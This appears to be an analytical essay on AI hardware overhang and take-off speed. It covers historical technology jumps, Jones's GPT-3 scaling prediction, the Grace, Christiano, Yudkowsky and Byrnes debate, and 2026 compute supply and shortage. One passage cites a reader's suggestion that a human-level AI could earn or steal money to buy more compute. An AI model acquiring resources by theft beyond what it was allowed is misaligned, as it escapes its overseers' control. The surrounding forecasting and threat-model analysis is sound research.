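If software improves steadily, developers will probably reach human level with a program that needs a lot of computing power to run, and then reduce how much it needs. They would still have the surplus hardware from training, which doesn't depend on how the software improved. But the further gain from better software would come slowly. If software efficiency grows 3.2-fold per year, it would take about six years before the same machines could run a thousand times as many copies. AIs doing the research might compress those years into months, but that speed would come from a feedback loop and not from the overhang alone.

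## Have other technologies jumped when a missing piece arrived?

A hardware overhang is one example of a resource going unused until someone supplies the one thing needed to exploit it. We can look at other technologies to see how often this leads to a sudden jump, and how long people take to use up the surplus.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, covers 38 trends, from the size of ships to the temperature at which materials superconduct. It defines a discontinuity as a jump well above the earlier trend, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, someone reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

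The researchers counted 88 jumps of at least ten years. Many of these were in records so patchy that the apparent jump could reflect a bad guess about the trend. Only 14 were longer than a century and also clearly broke an established trend. Ten events caused these 14 jumps, because some events caused jumps in more than one trend.

The ten are the Egyptian pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the German Paris Gun of the First World War, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a superconductor from 1987. The causes of these jumps have little in common. Nuclear weapons used a newly discovered source of energy, and the superconductor belonged to a new class of materials. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently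 because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that large was worth building, but it never filled its cargo holds. The plane and the missile had to pass a threshold, because only a complete ocean crossing counted as a record.

### How common are large jumps?

On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a clear jump of more than a century's worth of progress, or about 2% over twenty years. But the jumps accounted for 14% of all progress in the average trend.

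These figures are probably too high for technology in general. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers started from around ninety suggestions of things that might have jumped. They asked for ideas on Facebook and Quora, offered a reward for more, and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. This is a sensible way to find jumps, but it selects for them, so the group treats its rate as a loose upper bound.

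The results also depend on which curve the researchers fit to the earlier data. The Great Eastern was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which steepens faster and fits the Royal Navy's ships better.

Most of the jumps were in features that mattered little by themselves. Of the 88 jumps, 73 came from 16 trends that each tracked a single feature of a product, such as the height of a building. The six trends that came closest to measuring how well a product did its job had two jumps in total, each equal to less than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in energy per kilogram, but the researchers found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. General problem-solving ability is more like overall performance than a single feature, which suggests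 a lower rate of jumps for AI.

However, measuring jumps in years of progress makes them look small in a fast-moving field. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020. At that rate, a sudden thousandfold gain equals only 4.3 years of progress, less than half the minimum AI Impacts counts as a discontinuity. A lab that went from one artificial worker to a thousand overnight might therefore not qualify. The low rate of century-long jumps is a reason to doubt that AI will leap from human level to strong superintelligence, but it is weak evidence about smaller overhangs.

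### Five resources that were waiting

The table lists five cases that resemble an overhang in some way. Chess is the weakest match, but it has the best records.

| Technology | What was waiting | What was missing | How long it took to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transatlantic flight | Aircraft faster than ships | Enough range | About 40 years to carry more passengers than ships |
| Transatlantic telegraph | Telegraph lines on land | An undersea cable | 8 years from the first cable to a lasting one |
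| World Wide Web | Computers, modems and telephone lines | A shared standard and an easy browser | About 9 years to get half of American adults online |
| Image recognition | Graphics chips made for games | A neural network that could exploit them, and enough labeled photos | 3 years from untrained to trained human level |
| Chess | Desktop computers | Better programs | Decades |

By 1919 airplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years, but none had crossed the Atlantic nonstop, so those gains had not affected the record for the fastest crossing. That year John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the best ocean liner, and the record reflected all sixteen years of improvement at once. AI Impacts estimates that the jump equaled 351 years of progress at the previous rate. But the two men flew a modified bomber, and airlines still had to develop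 planes that could carry paying passengers safely.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of sending a short message across the Atlantic 2,085 years ahead of the trend set by ships. But the cable took 16 hours to transmit a message of 98 words, so a long letter would have arrived sooner by sea, and it failed after about a month. When the researchers instead measured how much information people could send and how far, they found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate between 1840 and 2015.

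The Web is a closer match, because it was mostly software and ran on machines that people already had. In Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), the software entrepreneur Steve Newman recalls his surprise at how fast a little-known technical standard became famous. He thinks this happened because many homes and offices already had computers with modems for AOL, CompuServe or company e-mail, and the modems used the existing telephone network.

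Even so, the Web took years to spread. Tim Berners-Lee released the first web software to the public in 1991, and Mosaic, the browser that made the Web popular, came out in 1993. About one in seven American adults used the internet in 1995, and about half did in 2000. The world didn't reach half until around 2018, because most people didn't already have a computer or a telephone line. People also had to learn about the Web, find a reason to use it and pay for a connection, and somebody had to make websites worth visiting.

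### Image recognition and chess

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won ImageNet, an annual contest in labeling photos, and set off the current era of deep learning (AI that uses neural networks with many layers). Its developers trained it on two graphics cards made for gamers. Programmers had been able to use such cards for general calculations since about 2007, so the hardware had been available for roughly five years. The basic type of network was older still, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* mentions an early example from 1998. Researchers had lacked an efficient way to train a large network on these cards and a big enough set of labeled photos, which the ImageNet dataset supplied in 2009.

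AlexNet won the 2012 image-recognition contest with an error rate of 16.4%, down from the previous best of 25.8% in 2011 and 28.2% in 2010. At the earlier pace, that drop would have taken almost four years, so AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet three years ahead of the trend. The estimate rises to as much as six years if halving the error rate is assumed to be equally hard at every level, or harder as errors get rarer. Both figures are little more than guesses, because only two earlier contests define the trend.

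After AlexNet, image recognition took another three years to improve from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one, according to AI Impacts (2020). Large-scale use of graphics chips took longer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that systems with more than 10,000 AI chips were still rare in 2019, seven years after AlexNet. By 2024, the AI company xAI had a system with 200,000.

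Chess programs crossed the human range slowly, over about 49 years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the first complete chess program, from 1957, at about a beginner's rating of 800, though the evidence for this is thin. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 40 years later, and in 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2,902, higher than any human rating before or since. In Go, where a neural network eventually beat the top players, the crossing took more than 30 years.

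Grace's 2013 survey found that progress was also fairly smooth. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* shows that the biggest departure from the trend came in 2007 and equaled a bit over five years of progress.

Hippke's tests showed that a 1994 desktop running modern software could have matched Kasparov. Chess therefore had a large hardware overhang for years, but there was no sudden jump because programmers found the missing software a little at a time.

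### Jones's prediction about GPT-3

A dated prediction is a fairer test than historical cases, which are easy to select after the fact. In late July 2020, Andy Jones predicted in *Are we in an AI overhang?* that GPT-3 would trigger projects a hundred times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook, with "timelines measured in months". Jones later interpreted this phrase as meaning 18 months at most.

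GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The table compares it with some of the largest models that followed. The figures for Megatron-Turing and PaLM are each model's published parameter count times its training tokens times six, the usual number of operations per parameter per token. The last three rows use outside estimates.

| Model | Release | Months after Jones's post | Training compute (GPT-3 = 1) |
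|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | October 2021 | 14 | About 3 |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 20 | About 8 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 32 | About 67 |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 40 | About 160 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 59 | About 1,600 |

Training runs grew as much as Jones predicted, but more slowly. After 18 months, the largest known run was about three times the size of GPT-3's, and it took more than three years to pass a hundred times. Release dates slightly exaggerate the delay, since OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and then spent months testing it, but even August 2022 was two years after Jones's post.

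Nine months after making the prediction, Jones called the post "pretty 'shrill'" and no longer expected a hundredfold increase within the 18 months, but still saw a substantial chance of a tenfold one. Measured by compute, the tenfold increase didn't happen in that time either, although PaLM came close a few months late.

Jones still believed the money was available, but had found it much harder than expected to persuade the people who controlled it. A widely read comment by the writer Gwern Branwen under the original post gave a similar explanation. Branwen thought OpenAI was betting that simple methods would keep improving with scale, while Google Brain preferred practical projects and DeepMind expected to build intelligence piece by piece, imitating the brain. Two years later, Branwen wrote that Google Brain and DeepMind had both moved a long way toward OpenAI's position.

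Hardware was a problem too. Jones estimated that training GPT-3 took the equivalent of 500 Nvidia V100 chips running for a year. A project a hundred times larger would have needed 50,000 of them for a year, or about 180,000 for 100 days. Better software might have reduced this several-fold, but hardly anyone had even 10,000 chips in one system. Jones had warned that connecting 500,000 chips is a very different problem from connecting 500, and that working out how to train on them might take longer than months.

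It is hard to say how much of the delay each cause explains. Epoch AI's estimates of lead times suggest that buying up to $1 billion of hardware takes around half a year, and Jones had expected the larger project to cost about that much. Even if engineering took another year, companies had more than a year in which they could have gone ahead and didn't, so doubt about scaling probably mattered at least as much as chips.

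That part of the delay might not recur with human-level AI. In 2020 executives had to risk hundreds of millions of dollars on a model that nobody had trained yet. A company that has a working human-level program can watch it do a job before paying for a second copy. Another difference is that Jones's overhang was in training, where even a convinced company has to wait months for the result.

### The AI boom as an overhang

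Newman describes the entire AI boom since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as another overhang. Factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and could switch to designs for AI. Huge amounts of text were already digital, and most office work had moved onto computers, where AI could be used on it. ChatGPT gave companies a reason to put all of this to use.

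Second Thoughts says that as a result, the world's supply of AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022. Epoch AI's data doesn't support a number that high. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, reports growth of 3.3-fold per year since 2022. Over the four years and four months to May 2026, when Newman was writing, that compounds to:

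3.3^4.33 ≈ 180

A thousandfold increase would have required almost fivefold growth every year.

A newer estimate, from October 2026, doesn't support the claim either. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold per year after that, which gives about a 50-fold increase between the start of 2023 and May 2026. For a thousandfold increase, quarterly additions would have had to grow another 20-fold in 2022, and almost all of that year came before ChatGPT's release.

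The discrepancy may come from how Epoch AI built its chip database. Its *AI Chip Sales* figures begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other companies. A running total of these figures leaves out all chips sold earlier, so it starts near zero and greatly overstates growth.

A 180-fold increase in a little over four years is still extraordinary, and the timing fits Newman's account. Growth surged in the year after ChatGPT and then slowed, as expected when people use up a surplus. But most of the new capacity consists of chips made after the boom began, and the gaming cards already in people's homes mostly stayed there. The surplus was in the ability to make AI chips quickly, and turning that into working data centers has taken years. By 2026, Newman thought the surplus had given way to a shortage.

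### Days or years?

In all these cases, people took years to use most of the potential that was already available, even when a record jumped in a day. The same is true of technologies that fell behind after an interruption. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* concludes that overhangs are uncommon among these technologies too, with land speed records a partial exception.

The reasons for the delays only partly apply to Bostrom's scenario. Airlines needed new planes, internet users needed connections, and AI companies needed data centers. A lab that copies a finished program onto servers it already controls needs none of these. Copying software onto existing machines doesn't have to take years. In January 2003, a computer worm called Slammer infected most of the machines vulnerable to it, about 75,000, within about ten minutes, though it was a tiny program that did nothing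 useful.

AI Impacts has a better objection to a sudden jump. Nearly all software is cheap to copy, so if copying alone caused jumps, jumps would be common. In the group's example, developers can put a new audio player on millions of computers, but each already has one that is almost as good, so the world's ability to play music barely changes. By the same reasoning, a human-level program would mostly replace slightly weaker AI on the same servers. Copying could therefore only enlarge a jump that had some other cause.

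One possible reply is that a small improvement can have a large effect, as it did in Alcock and Brown's flight. Their plane was only somewhat better than planes that couldn't cross the Atlantic, but it broke the record by a wide margin. Perhaps an AI that is almost good enough to work without supervision is similarly of limited use, while a slightly better one can replace a person entirely. AI Impacts doubts this, because jobs consist of many tasks and people vary widely in skill, so AI would overtake them at different times in different kinds of work. That argument is persuasive for the economy as a whole, but less so for a single job in which a person has to check everything because of one remaining weakness. Fixing that weakness could free every copy of the AI from supervision at once.

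There is therefore no historical example of a large surplus turning into useful work within days. Copying can be that fast, however, so surplus hardware could become useful within days if the first human-level program were far more useful than whatever the same servers were running the day before.

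## Would developers have used the spare compute already?

Spare hardware can cause a jump only if it is still unused when human-level AI arrives. Katja Grace doubted that it would be. Commenting on Bostrom's chapter in 2014, she accepted that a project whose human-level AI ran on very little hardware could cheaply buy much more. But she thought it odd that a project would get that far without having bought it already. Her reasoning has four steps:

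1. Extra compute improves AI systems well before they reach human level.
2. It can partly replace good software, so a developer with a mediocre algorithm can often get the same result from a bigger machine.
3. Developers therefore buy compute early, while it is still a cheap way to improve their systems.
4. By the time a system reaches human level, its developers are already using most of the compute they can get.

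Grace made the same argument about Bostrom's content overhang. She asked why a machine that could read at enormous speed wouldn't have read most of the internet while it was still becoming intelligent. The development of language models later supported her argument.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* adds that a promising project would run close to the limit of the hardware it could get, which would make testing and tuning slow. The essay argues that it is implausible that researchers would spend years on primitive machines and then scale up just when they had almost nothing left to develop.

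The historical evidence is weaker for the third step than for the others. AI researchers moved to cheaper machines between the 1960s and the 1990s because money was short. Companies were slow to follow GPT-3 with much larger models, partly because the people who controlled budgets doubted that scaling would be worth the expense. Grace's argument is strongest when developers have money and believe that more compute will help.

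### How much room would be left?

Suppose two labs could each get 100,000 chips at short notice. The first already runs its AI on 50,000 of them, and the second uses only 100. Suppose also that when their software reaches human level, each system needs all of its lab's current chips to do one person's work. By expanding to 100,000 chips, the first lab could go from one artificial worker to two, and the second could go from one to a thousand.

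A real heavy user would have many more workers than that, because the chips that trained a model can run a great many copies of it. Grace's objection doesn't remove this surplus. But the same chips could have run copies of the lab's previous model the day before. If that model was nearly as good, the lab's large workforce is not a sudden gain.

The frugal lab's thousandfold surplus shrinks if its AI is worth scaling up for some time before it reaches human level. The table assumes that the lab doubles its compute every six months once its systems become useful, and that 100,000 chips remain the limit.

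| Years of useful AI before human level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room left to grow | 1,000-fold | 250-fold | 63-fold | 16-fold | 4-fold | None |

But the supply of chips grows too, so a surplus would last longer than this. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold per year, and the world's AI computing capacity about 3.3-fold. The largest training runs are therefore gaining on the supply by a factor of only about 1.5 per year. At that rate, a thousandfold surplus would take almost 17 years to disappear.

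### Slightly worse systems come first

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a more general version of the objection in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is already extremely valuable. If a company could raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world, he reasoned, then six months earlier someone would almost certainly have found it worthwhile to raise $5 billion for an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and to collect the profits in the meantime. If that pattern holds for several years, investors will have bought most of the available compute before the final system exists.

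Christiano calls this a slow take-off, but the change he describes is still fast. He counts a take-off as slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year.

He also argues that if general ability is very useful, developers will try to get it as early as possible, even if the result is slow or expensive to run. The first general AI would then need a lot of compute per copy, so the overhang ratio would start out low.

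Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Christiano's essay line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepts that a slightly worse AI will exist in some sense, but doubts that it will be the one whose exciting result persuades a company's board to spend $100 million on scaling up. He also finds it plausible that the first AI with general ability will be weaker than a human, but sees no reason to think that progress would still take years once the project got 100 times more compute.

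Grace questions whether the project could get 100 times more compute. It could only if it had been using a small share of the compute available to it. GPT-3 gives some support to both sides. Large investments came well after its impressive result, as Yudkowsky would expect, but while models were still far from human level, as Christiano would expect.

### When nobody has a reason to buy

Grace's first step fails if a method doesn't work at all until someone finds a missing idea, because nobody would buy 100,000 chips for a program that does nothing useful on 100.

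*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* calls this a case of "missing gears", after a machine that can't run until its last parts are in place. Its example is whole brain emulation, where doing 99% of the work presumably gives far less than 99% of the ability. If no such gear is missing, and the remaining breakthroughs are all about equally large, as they are in the model, the size of the last step depends on how many remain. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has listed four, including cumulative learning and the ability to manage one's own thinking. With four equal steps to go, the last one covers a quarter of the remaining distance, compared with 1% if there are a hundred.

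The first AI built on the missing idea will probably be a clumsy version that uses the same spare hardware less well, but it might come only a week before the good one. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the first nuclear reactor, built at the University of Chicago, where a pile that could almost sustain a chain reaction existed only an hour earlier. Developers would use up the surplus on a slightly worse AI only if it arrived early enough for them to notice it, raise money and install chips, which takes months at least.

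A small project might also succeed unexpectedly. A team with $1 million of hardware could be in the frugal lab's position because nobody would lend it more. One reader, replying to Grace, suggested that a human-level AI could earn or steal the money for more compute. The reader thought this would matter only for a project run by a few people in a basement, since a government project would have large resources from the start.

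*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* warns that dividing a program's work among many machines takes time. This would slow a small team that wanted one faster or smarter system, but it wouldn't stop the team from putting a separate copy on each machine.

Christiano thinks such surprises are unlikely in a field as crowded as AI. He told Yudkowsky that small ideas rarely have big effects without a lot of further work, and that this pattern holds more reliably as more people search an area. Yudkowsky offers Bitcoin as a counterexample, because nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year earlier with 95% of the ideas and a tenth of the transactions. But hardly anyone was working on digital currencies then, while thousands of well-funded researchers now look for better AI methods.

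### A kind of AI that needs little compute

In Yudkowsky's older scenario, a small team with very little hardware builds an AI that improves itself to superintelligence within days, weeks or perhaps months. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defends a version that doesn't need self-improvement. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he expects that language models will never reach superintelligence, and that a different learning method, closer to the human brain's, will reach it with far less compute.

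Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train such a system from scratch and run it at human level and speed. He also guesses that training would take less than a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. These guesses roughly agree. Training Google's PaLM in 2022 took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and a card performing 10^14 operations per second would need nine or ten months to do a thousandth of that.

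This scenario avoids Grace's objection. Developers would have bought enormous amounts of compute, as she expected, but for a method that needs much more of it. When the more efficient method arrived, the same data centers could switch to it. Byrnes expects enough chips will already exist to run hundreds of millions of human-level systems.

Training that needed little compute would also let a lab quickly use the surplus to make its AI smarter. The 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples does about 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second during training. If Byrnes is right, it could repeat the original training in about a minute and do a run a thousand times larger in about 17 hours. With language models, a larger run takes months. These estimates assume that the work divides well among many chips. A system that learned mainly from its own experience, as people do, might have to go through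 much of that experience in order.

Byrnes also thinks that very little research separates the first impressive version from superintelligence, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. A hundred researchers could do 30 person-years of work in under four months if they could divide it evenly, which would be a moderate take-off in Bostrom's terms. A fast take-off would require the true figure to be near the bottom of Byrnes's range.

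His best evidence is the brain, which learns everything from language to engineering even though its basic design has to fit into a small genome. Its low power use also shows that today's AI could become much more efficient. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* compares a data center that uses as much electricity as a small city with a person who uses about as much as a large light bulb. The brain is a good reason to believe that a much more efficient method exists, but it is little help in predicting whether researchers will find that method all at once or through many partial versions, each useful enough to scale up.

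Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in profitable technologies, though he mentions a few, such as wheels on suitcases. He explains why nobody has found the new method yet by comparing the search to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that remained unproved in 2025 despite a $1 million prize. An idea can be simple in hindsight and still be very hard to find. A separate objection is that existing AI will find the new method as part of a steady acceleration in research. Byrnes expects language models to be only a helpful tool in the search, and adds that the new method would bring the same dangers whoever found it.

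A reader commenting on *Foom & Doom 1* raises a more serious problem for a sudden jump. Developers could combine the new method with language models, or use around 10^26 FLOP of the best data to train it to imitate people. Early versions might then be useful long before the method could reach human level by itself. Labs would have a reason to run them on large clusters, and the spare compute would shrink before the final version arrived.

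### The overhang enlarges a jump that something else starts

A missing idea, a lucky small team and a new method that needs little compute all begin with a sudden improvement in software. AI Impacts' objection about copying software therefore applies to all three, because spare hardware enlarges the jump but doesn't cause it. If someone finished human-level software today, it might well spread quickly to a lot of hardware, but the software itself would be a huge jump over anything those machines had run before.

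AI Impacts makes the same point about brain size. If larger computers made AI much more intelligent, as larger brains may do for animals, developers would have every reason to use very large computers long before AI reached human level, unless the opportunity to benefit from them appeared suddenly. AI Impacts also considers whether intelligence depends on one simple algorithm, but finds this argument unconvincing because people have invented many simple things and large jumps are still rare.

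Suppose a discovery makes software ten times more efficient overnight. The heavy user can also double the compute it uses, for a total gain of 20-fold. The frugal lab can use 1,000 times more compute, for a total gain of 10,000-fold. Without the discovery, neither lab has any particular reason to expand that night rather than a year earlier.

So the counter-reply is right that an overhang needs a trigger, but the size of the surplus still matters a great deal, because a 10,000-fold increase in a lab's artificial workforce would have very different consequences from a 20-fold increase. The trigger can also be fairly small. If the frugal lab's software improves just enough to become worth using, most of its 10,000-fold gain comes from hardware.

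### Does the search for software use up the hardware?

The formula for the surplus assumes that software and hardware improve independently. Under this assumption, chips get cheaper while researchers look for the right program, and the search uses none of the spare chips. The assumption is wrong if finding better algorithms requires large experiments, because researchers would then have to use the hardware to finish the software.

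AI Impacts divides AI development into searching for a good design, training a system and running it. It reports a common view that the search takes much more compute than training, and training much more than running. Suppose one copy runs on one chip, training takes 10,000 chips for three months, and researchers need the equivalent of 40 training runs to find the right design. To finish the search in a year, a lab must keep 100,000 chips busy. The search leaves fewer idle chips in the world, but when it succeeds, the lab can switch its own 100,000 chips to running copies. How sudden the change is would again depend on how good the lab's previous systems were.

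In economic terms, researchers and compute are complements if more of one helps little without more of the other, and substitutes if researchers can make up for a lack of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that they could be either. More researchers could reduce the number of experiments needed by choosing better ones or designing them more carefully.

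Labs' budgets give mixed evidence on whether compute and staff are substitutes or complements. Compute has become cheaper relative to wages. If compute and staff were complements, labs should have shifted spending toward staff to keep up with the extra compute. They haven't, which suggests substitutes. But an experiment at the size of the leading models has become much more expensive relative to wages, and labs have shifted spending toward compute, which suggests complements. The answer therefore depends on whether important discoveries require experiments at full size.

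Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, identifies the same crux in the debate over self-improving AI. Some evidence suggests that large experiments are needed. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small models but not in large ones. Ideas can also fail in small models but work in large ones. Training a model to reason step by step would plausibly have been a waste of time with GPT-2, even if someone had thought of it then. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that many past improvements helped more as training runs grew.

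Even so, a small experiment can reveal a large advantage. In the comparison by Gundlach and colleagues, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. One modern chip can do 10^15 operations in a few seconds. The researchers knew which design to test, while someone searching in 2016 would have had to try many bad ones. But once that person had the right idea, a few small runs of increasing size could have shown that its advantage grew with compute.

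This means an overhang is possible even if most software research needs a lot of compute. A small team working with toy models could find the idea, as Byrnes expects, when large clusters built for other methods already exist elsewhere. The surplus would be smaller if the idea worked only at full scale, because someone would have to use all of a large cluster just to discover that it works.

### Observations that would favor each side

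A lab could test for a threshold by training a series of models with the same methods and different amounts of compute. If a model with half the compute is almost as useful as one with the full amount, developers probably had a good reason to scale up earlier, and Grace and Christiano's argument holds. If the model with half the compute is nearly useless, they may have had no such reason. The test has to measure whether models can complete whole jobs as well as how they score on exams, because a system can improve steadily on exams and still be unable to do a job alone.

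If Christiano is right, spending should rise with each useful improvement, well before AI reaches human level. The fivefold yearly growth in training compute for language models fits this prediction. It would be evidence against his argument if a much better system appeared and its developers could still increase their compute a hundredfold within weeks.

The best evidence for Byrnes's view would be a small team matching the leading models with a thousandth of their training compute, using a new learning method and without distilling a larger lab's model. Weaker evidence would be a new method that beat transformers in small experiments by a margin that grew as compute increased. If years of well-funded research on alternatives produced only modest gains, or gains that appeared only on the largest clusters, a large surplus of compute that one discovery could put to use would become less likely.

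## How much spare compute is there in 2026, and what do forecasters expect?

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). H100-equivalents compare chips by how many 8-bit operations they can perform per second, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

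The total was probably a little over 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. World capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest one-year comparison listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and nine months of growth at that rate would raise the total from 20 million to 41 million. Extrapolating from quarterly additions gives nearly the same answer. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, so companies added about 13 million H100-equivalents that year, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have been growing about 2.5-fold per year. Extending that trend gives 42 million by the end of September and 53 million by the end of December. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, twice as many as in the previous quarter.

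These totals are uncertain. Epoch AI says most of its intervals span about a factor of two. It estimates that its separate database of known data centers covered about 46% (range 30 to 79%) of the world's operating AI compute in December 2026.

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the stock at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. Much of this capacity serves other companies, so a lab may use far more or far fewer chips than it or its parent company owns. The table gives median estimates of use from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column shows how much each lab's compute would grow if the lab took over all of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents then in operation.

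| Lab | In use, December 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Growth from taking over all operating chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 9-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10-fold |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 13-fold |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16-fold |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 26-fold |

Even all the world's AI chips would therefore have given a leading lab only about one order of magnitude more compute. A small team could still gain the "several orders of magnitude" that Bostrom describes. If the team's human-level program ran on 100 H100s, it could in principle expand 160,000-fold by using all the world's AI chips.

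A modest expansion can still involve a very large number of AI workers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's systems. But the same chips would already have been running slightly weaker AI, so the last column of the table better shows how much a lab could suddenly gain from hardware.

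### Idle chips and busy chips

A chip is spare if it is idle, or if its owner would drop its current work to run human-level AI. Very few chips seem to be idle in 2026.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count compute as idle if it is switched off or not in use, including backup machines, machines that are down and new racks not yet in service. In their example of how an AI company might report its chip use, 7% of compute is idle. This figure is illustrative, not a measurement.

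More unused chips are probably on their way to data centers. Epoch AI thinks only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating. Most of the rest were waiting to be delivered or installed. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but later that year said it took weeks. These chips would add to a take-off that lasts months, but very little to one that lasts days.

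If 7% of the operating chips were also idle, switching on every idle chip in the world, including those still in boxes, would have raised the compute in use by 34 to 79%, which is less than one doubling.

Most of the potential surplus is therefore chips that are already in use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes three main uses at the largest owners: renting chips to customers, supplying their own AI labs, and running products such as search and advertising. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. By outside estimates, Meta used roughly half of its chips in mid-2025 to choose which posts and ads users see. It then shifted its priorities toward frontier AI.

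Google and Meta could reassign the chips behind their own products without negotiating with anyone, although those products earn much of their revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to make deals with other companies. In spring 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 had been the largest AI data center in the world in early 2025, but it increased the compute Anthropic had been using at the end of 2025 by only about a quarter.

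The room for such deals may also shrink. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world total triples. Their share reaches 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. Taking over everyone else's chips would increase their compute fivefold at the start, but only by about a fifth after five years. If human-level AI arrives then, it will have many more chips to run on, but most of them will already be running earlier models.

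### The shortage of 2026

In spring 2026, AI companies were struggling to find enough compute for their customers. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes frequent outages at Anthropic. The service that lets other companies' software use its Claude models was available 98.95% of the time over the 90 days to April 8. It was down for about 23 hours, compared with 13 minutes at the 99.99% availability that established cloud companies usually achieve.

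OpenAI announced that it would close its video app Sora, partly to free compute for coding and business products. GitHub set new limits on its coding assistant, and other companies began charging heavy users by the token. The hourly rental price of an Nvidia Blackwell chip rose 48% in two months, from $2.75 to $4.08. CoreWeave started requiring smaller customers to sign contracts for three years instead of one.

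Agents were a large part of the cause. OpenAI's service for software developers processed 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and 15 billion at the end of March. At that pace, its use would grow about sixfold in a year, compared with the 4.6-fold growth that Li calculated for the world's capacity to run agents. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

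The shortage probably lasted into the autumn, though the evidence is thinner. By September, Google was renting capacity from SpaceX despite owning more AI chips than any other company. In November, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still described demand as exceeding supply, but its main example was a December 2025 remark by an executive at the memory maker Micron. Bank of America's analysts expected the shortage to continue until at least 2029.

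IFP, a think tank that studied exports to China, judged that installed H200s, chips from the generation before Blackwell, also remained fully used, although it found weak demand for new ones. This is strong evidence against a large reserve of idle chips. An owner who can rent out a Blackwell chip for $4 an hour has little reason to leave it switched off.

The shortage is much weaker evidence against a surplus created by a better method. Suppose a million chips are running AI agents around the clock, customers are waiting for more, and someone finds a way to do the same work with a hundredth of the compute. The old workload now fits on 10,000 chips, and the other 990,000 are free. Rental prices the day before would not have predicted this, because they reflect demand for chips under known methods. Byrnes's scenario, in which a new kind of AI takes over data centers built for language models,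 is therefore compatible with a severe shortage. High prices could even make the eventual surplus larger by encouraging companies to build more data centers.

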